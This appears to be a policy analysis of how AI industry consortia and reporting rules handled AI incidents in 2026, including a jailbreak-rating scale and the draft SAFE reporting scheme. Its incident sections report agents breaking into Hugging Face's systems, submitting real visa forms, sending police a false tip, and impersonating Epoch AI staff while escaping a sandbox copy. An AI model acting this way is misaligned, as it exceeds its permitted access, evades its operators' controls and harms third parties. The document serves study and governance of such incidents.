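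For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down for safety. Most opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The *Allied Tube* vote, over an electrical safety code, is one example. The Chamber published only selected, unnamed replies, so they are a poor measure of opinion across the profession.

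Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct than a statute, but it would not stop private lawsuits, and AI companies already face one. In September 2026, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The claim is only an allegation, and one of the four, SpaceXAI, was not an FMF member. Even so, the lawsuit gives every company's lawyers a concrete reason to worry about joint decisions on releases.

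The bill would give little protection to a consortium that used exclusion as a penalty. Its protection for sharing, like the 2015 Act's, does not cover boycotts. The protection for delays has no such exception, so members might argue that they could expel a company for breaking an agreed delay. A court would have to decide whether the expulsion was part of the delay or a separate boycott.

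## How has membership affected cooperation over real AI incidents?

Victims, developers and government testers reported the AI incidents that became public in 2026. There is no public sign that a consortium passed on the warning in any of them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) exchange warnings in private, so some of their cooperation may have gone unseen. SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's scheme for such incidents, was still a draft in early September.

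### What the FMF's sharing agreement has produced

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the agreement should cover. In June 2026, Meserole described it to Congress as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" to which all six members were party.

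The agreement is deliberately limited to three kinds of information that members can share: flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argued that well-defined categories bring together the teams who fix such problems and keep them from being overwhelmed by messages they can't use. Nothing the FMF has published suggests that a member must report a particular event or meet a deadline. The agreement's full text is not public, as a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out, so outsiders can't check whether or how the FMF enforces it.

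The most concrete results appear in the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had used the exchange to prepare guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either an honest researcher or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus infects cells. If one company's model answers such a question and another's refuses, an attacker will use the first, so developers have good reason to discuss which requests their models should refuse. The FMF said the work included documents on how models should respond and sets of test questions.

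OpenAI, a member of the FMF, said it was sharing information about distillation through the forum, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. This is some confirmation that members use the FMF for current problems.

The FMF's plan to share with non-members seems to have made little progress. In February it intended to start with other frontier developers. In May it wrote that it had so far piloted sharing only among its members and was working to include other companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, a web page that lists news of the exchange, had announced no pilot with non-members by the end of June, and the FMF did not mention one when it released its jailbreak scale in November. It may have begun a pilot without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that it did.

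### A jailbreak scale for outsiders

The jailbreak scale is the FMF's clearest recent offer to companies outside it. Version 1.0 covers jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. Assessors score each jailbreak on its power, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery, and combine the four scores into a rating.

Suppose a developer learns of two jailbreaks on the same day. One gets the model to write working attack code, but only after an expert has spent hours tailoring the conversation. The other produces slightly weaker code, but anyone can copy the prompt from a web forum. A developer that looked only at the code might fix the first jailbreak first, although far more people could use the second. A common scale for rating jailbreaks would help developers decide which to fix first and whether a competitor's warning needs an immediate response.

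The scale works only if people apply it the same way. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings correspond to real differences in risk. It invited comments from anyone until 21 December 2026 and will consult its members about which suggestions to adopt.

It is too early to tell whether the scale will speed up any fixes. It covers jailbreaks, which people carry out on models, so it has little to do with the most alarming incidents of 2026, in which models broke into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to.

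### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, two OpenAI models broke into its systems and took answers to the test from its database. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, blame insufficient safeguards around the test. Hugging Face was one of several organisations the models hacked, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

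Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI's team contacted them, according to Mboizi (2026) in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*. Mboizi gives no times for the detection or the first contact, so it is unclear how long Hugging Face faced an attacker it couldn't identify. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI also notified the EU authorities.

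No account of the breach mentions a consortium channel. The FMF's exchange connects only its members, and Hugging Face was not one. The Open Secure AI Alliance launched about a week after the breach. If the FMF had extended its exchange to companies such as Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had a contact there, but its security staff could reach Hugging Face without a consortium. A mailing list also can't fix a delay caused by OpenAI not noticing what its models were doing, and a delay of that kind would have mattered more.

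Other developers might have gained more from an early private warning. Matias and Zhang write that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that had not previously been discovered or disclosed. Learning about one failure apparently gave companies a reason to search their own records. Membership in the FMF would have let them start that search earlier only if OpenAI told its fellow members before it told the public. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

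The breach also doesn't fit neatly into the FMF's categories. A badly isolated test environment is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. A member could still describe what the models did as a capability of concern, since that category includes cyberattacks and a model's ability to act autonomously. Members could therefore probably share a lesson like this one, but an engineer who needed to share it quickly might have to consult a lawyer first.

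The investigation exposed another gap in cooperation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that closed AI had "blocked essential forensics" and that an open-weight model had helped contain the intrusion. Investigators have to examine the attacker's commands, but a commercial model trained to refuse help with hacking may refuse to analyse them, because it can't easily distinguish a victim's security team from a criminal asking about the same commands. Victims can avoid this problem by running an open model themselves, since they control its restrictions. They can also keep sensitive logs on their own computers.

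Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, and one refusal doesn't show that closed models are generally useless to defenders. In June, before the breach, Meserole told Congress about Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which give trusted security specialists access to advanced capabilities. It is unclear whether Hugging Face belonged to either. The companies run these programmes separately, and a victim that had joined neither would have to apply during an attack.

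A consortium could improve on this with fairly little effort. The FMF's members could agree on a single emergency procedure for checking that a caller works for a company under attack, and then give that person a less restricted model for a few days. Criminals might try to impersonate victims, so the check would have to be both quick and reliable. But the procedure would benefit the public, especially non-members.

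### How other incidents came to light

Anthropic's models had also entered real systems during security tests. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" aimed at real people and organisations (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Both companies belong to the FMF, but the public learned of this behaviour from a government.

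In October Anthropic disclosed several more unintended actions by its models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes two of them. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

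In the other case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected it in late September. The police learned about it in early October and criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so a faster channel between companies would have saved little time. A consortium could have helped only indirectly, for example by sharing software that detects when an agent sends messages outside its test. The police also don't belong to any AI consortium, and neither do most of the people an AI agent might contact by mistake.

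Anthropic's disclosures went further than OpenAI's in one respect, because the State Department and the Philadelphia police might never have worked out on their own that an AI model was responsible. The victim of OpenAI's breach had its own security team, which discovered the attack while it was happening. A company gives up more by reporting an incident nobody else has noticed, so such a report is a better signal of candour. But Anthropic made its disclosures after a summer of breaches had put every developer under scrutiny, so its candour can't be credited to FMF membership.

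Two small organisations made a detailed disclosure without a consortium. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts how, in October, a testing company called Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they probed for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they realised it was a copy and twice went back to the live one.

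Nobody was harmed, and no regulator required a report. The two organisations published accounts on the same day, and Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor the agents throughout, and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each side was open because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, though both could also improve their reputations by being open. Neely's explanation suggests that a victim who can speak publicly may put more pressure on a company than its fellow consortium members do, but only if the victim knows whose agent it was.

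GovAI's list of the sources from which the public learned about the recent incidents includes independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies that rogue agents breached, and government testers, but no industry consortium. This doesn't count heavily against the FMF, which never promised to inform the public, but it means people outside the industry can't rely on it to tell them about its members' accidents.

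### What SAFE would require

The Open Secure AI Alliance published its draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which sets out rules for reporting future breaches, on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat were among the members that wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). One of these companies was also one of the main victims of the July breach.

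SAFE is meant for companies that build AI or put it to use, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers, and operators of critical infrastructure. Governments could observe but not control it. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report:

- an AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without permission;
- it breaches confidential information;
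- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also have to report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including the prompts, a record of each step the agent took, the tools it used, and its permissions and credentials. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an event even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This rule fits the summer's incidents, which happened during tests.

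Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* describe a series of deadlines.

| Deadline | What the member would have to do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers whose data has credibly been exposed |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
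| 90 days | Report on progress in fixing the problem |

A member that discovered a breach on a Monday morning would contact the victim immediately, warn exposed customers by Thursday and send SAFE its report by Friday. The FMF has warned that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that a company already knows the cause. SAFE's staged timetable partly addresses this concern, because the first report can be brief and the member has weeks to investigate before it publishes anything. But the exception for legal reasons is broad, and a cautious lawyer could use it to delay publication for a long time.

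Deadlines also do little to speed up detection. If SAFE's deadlines ran from the day a company discovered an incident, Anthropic could have met them in the Philadelphia case even though two months passed before the discovery. Deadlines that ran from the day of the incident would mostly have passed before the company knew anything had happened. SAFE's requirement to keep detailed records may help more, because a company with good records is more likely to find a problem when it looks for one.

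The Philadelphia tip might not count as a reportable event, because SAFE is mostly about security breaches and an agent can cause trouble without one. Anyone can send the police a tip or open a visa form on a public website, so neither of Anthropic's models clearly broke into anything, although both did something their operator had not asked for.

### Near misses

SAFE's most valuable reports could be about failed attacks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar systems need to know about it. He also argued that existing schemes for reporting software flaws are a poor fit for agents. When an agent uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no faulty code to repair and no flaw to assign a number to.

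Near misses are difficult to report because there can be so many of them. If a developer runs a million agent sessions a week, and the agent tries and fails to get past a restriction in one of every 10,000, that makes 100 near misses a week. At two hours per report, the company would need five full-time staff to write them up, and someone at SAFE would have to read them. A scheme could instead collect a weekly count and a full account of the few most serious cases.

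GovAI would have governments require reports of near misses, while the FMF prefers voluntary channels for most of them. SAFE falls between the two because companies would choose whether to join, but members would have to report. This is a sensible compromise if enough developers join.

### Why a company might stay silent

Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation. He compared an aircraft's flight recorder to an agent's "harness", the software around the model that lets it use tools and can record everything it does. Security experts could read that record after an accident and recommend better controls for the whole industry.

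SAFE lacks much of what makes the aviation system work, as TinyFish argues. In aviation, NASA holds the reports instead of the regulator. People who send qualifying reports get protection from penalties, and NASA removes their identities before the reports enter its database. SAFE offers no safe harbour. Under its draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a company suing a member could demand the records the member had kept for SAFE.

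Another weakness of the comparison is that pilots and other individuals write most of the aviation reports, while companies would write SAFE's. The individuals worry mainly about their own licences, whereas a company's lawyers would review each report with a lawsuit in mind. Protecting companies as generously as NASA's system protects pilots would also be harder to justify, because the victim of a break-in may deserve compensation. A narrower rule could stop courts from using the report itself as evidence but still let the victim sue over the break-in.

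A company that broke SAFE's rules by staying silent would face no announced penalty. The Linux Foundation describes the scheme as a way to learn, "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement". Expelling the company would have little effect either, because the alliance's tools are open to everyone. The main risk of silence would be that the victim reported the incident first.

Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of the security companies and businesses that make up most of the alliance. Many of them would be reporting attacks by someone else's agents, so SAFE could collect useful reports from victims even if developers rarely reported incidents caused by their own agents.

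### Who takes part in SAFE

On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance was still asking for comments on the SAFE draft. It had not announced that SAFE was operating or that any company had agreed to its terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members. Cybersecurity Dive thought it unclear how much support SAFE would get without OpenAI and Anthropic, which it considered the two most influential companies in AI. Models from those two companies had also caused the breaches that led to the proposal.

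Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to both groups, could in principle report an incident to SAFE and warn OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the FMF. They would need to follow each group's confidentiality rules separately, because they would have no right to pass on what a competitor told them through the FMF.

In June the FMF's Meserole argued against adding more channels, telling Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. The July breach weakened his case, since the existing channels had no obvious place for a victim like Hugging Face. But it did not show that a new body would have done better, because Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and SAFE's first report would have arrived days later.

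### Legal duties to report

Reporting laws apply to a developer whether or not it has joined a consortium. Unlike a voluntary scheme, they could force an unwilling company to report incidents, though so far they have done this only partly.

In the Hugging Face breach, a model broke into another company's live systems. California requires developers to report certain serious AI incidents, but according to GovAI, state officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, so the developer had no duty to tell the state. OpenAI notified the EU, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation of an incident, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The investigations into the breach were voluntary and limited, and left important questions open.

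New York has also introduced regulation. In a memo responding to it, Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that covers more than the leading developers' models. They note that in June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, powered by AI models that anyone can download. Half of the agents that people download are designed to operate in unconstrained environments. If one of those agents attacked a hospital, the model's developer might not know. A consortium of frontier developers wouldn't hear about it either, but SAFE might if the hospital or its security company were a member.

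GovAI also makes recommendations that would fill some of the gaps consortia leave. It wants reporting laws to cover models in training, testing and internal use, where several of the 2026 incidents began. It recommends that independent investigators examine serious cases and that developers follow up with a plan to fix the failure. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Without them, a victim may not know which company to call, and one consortium member's agent could attack another member without either company knowing the other was involved.

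The US government moved quickly in October, after Anthropic's disclosures. The White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and put the Pentagon official Emil Michael in charge of designing a process. A day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action without instructions and defeats the limits its operator had set, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. Actions caused by an attacker, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, don't count.

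This definition covers the visa applications more clearly than SAFE's list does. The agencies also describe a channel for reporting near misses, and ask developers to keep records that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Companies outside the FMF can do all of this too, which reduces members' advantage in reaching officials after an accident.

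The practices are voluntary, and a company that reports candidly may still give plaintiffs or prosecutors evidence of what it knew and when. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post on a software vendor's website, reported in November that the task force had advised agencies to limit penalties for 12 months for companies that report. If that is right, reporting to the government would be safer than reporting to SAFE. But agencies can't stop private lawsuits, and a company might hesitate to rely on a promise that could lapse after a year.

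### Where membership made a difference

The effect of membership differs from case to case, and depends on who needed the warning.

| Case | Did membership speed up cooperation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private warnings among FMF members | Probably, by an unknown amount | Members say the exchange improved their safeguards, but the FMF gives no dates or counts |
| Tracing distillation | Probably | OpenAI confirmed using the FMF, and each company sees only part of a campaign |
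| Warning Hugging Face in July | Apparently not | It was outside the FMF and stopped the attack before OpenAI made contact |
| Helping other developers check for similar breaches | Impossible to assess | They could have learned from the FMF or from the news |
| Anthropic's visa forms and police tip | Apparently not | The recipients were outside the industry, and in the police case detection caused most of the delay |
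| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Apparently not | The two published their accounts without a consortium's help |
| SAFE | Too early to assess | It was still a draft in September |

The two positive judgements rest mainly on what members say about themselves. The FMF could make them much easier to check without revealing any secrets. Once a year, it could publish the number of warnings that members sent, the typical time between discovering a problem and sending a warning, and the number of warnings that led to a fix, without saying which company sent each warning.

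Researchers could then compare members with developers outside the exchange. If a jailbreak worked on several companies' models, and members blocked it within 3 days while xAI and Mistral took 30, the exchange would be a likely reason for the gap. Larger security teams could also explain it. The FMF's promised pilot with non-members would therefore be a better test, if the FMF recorded how quickly those companies fixed jailbreaks before it began.
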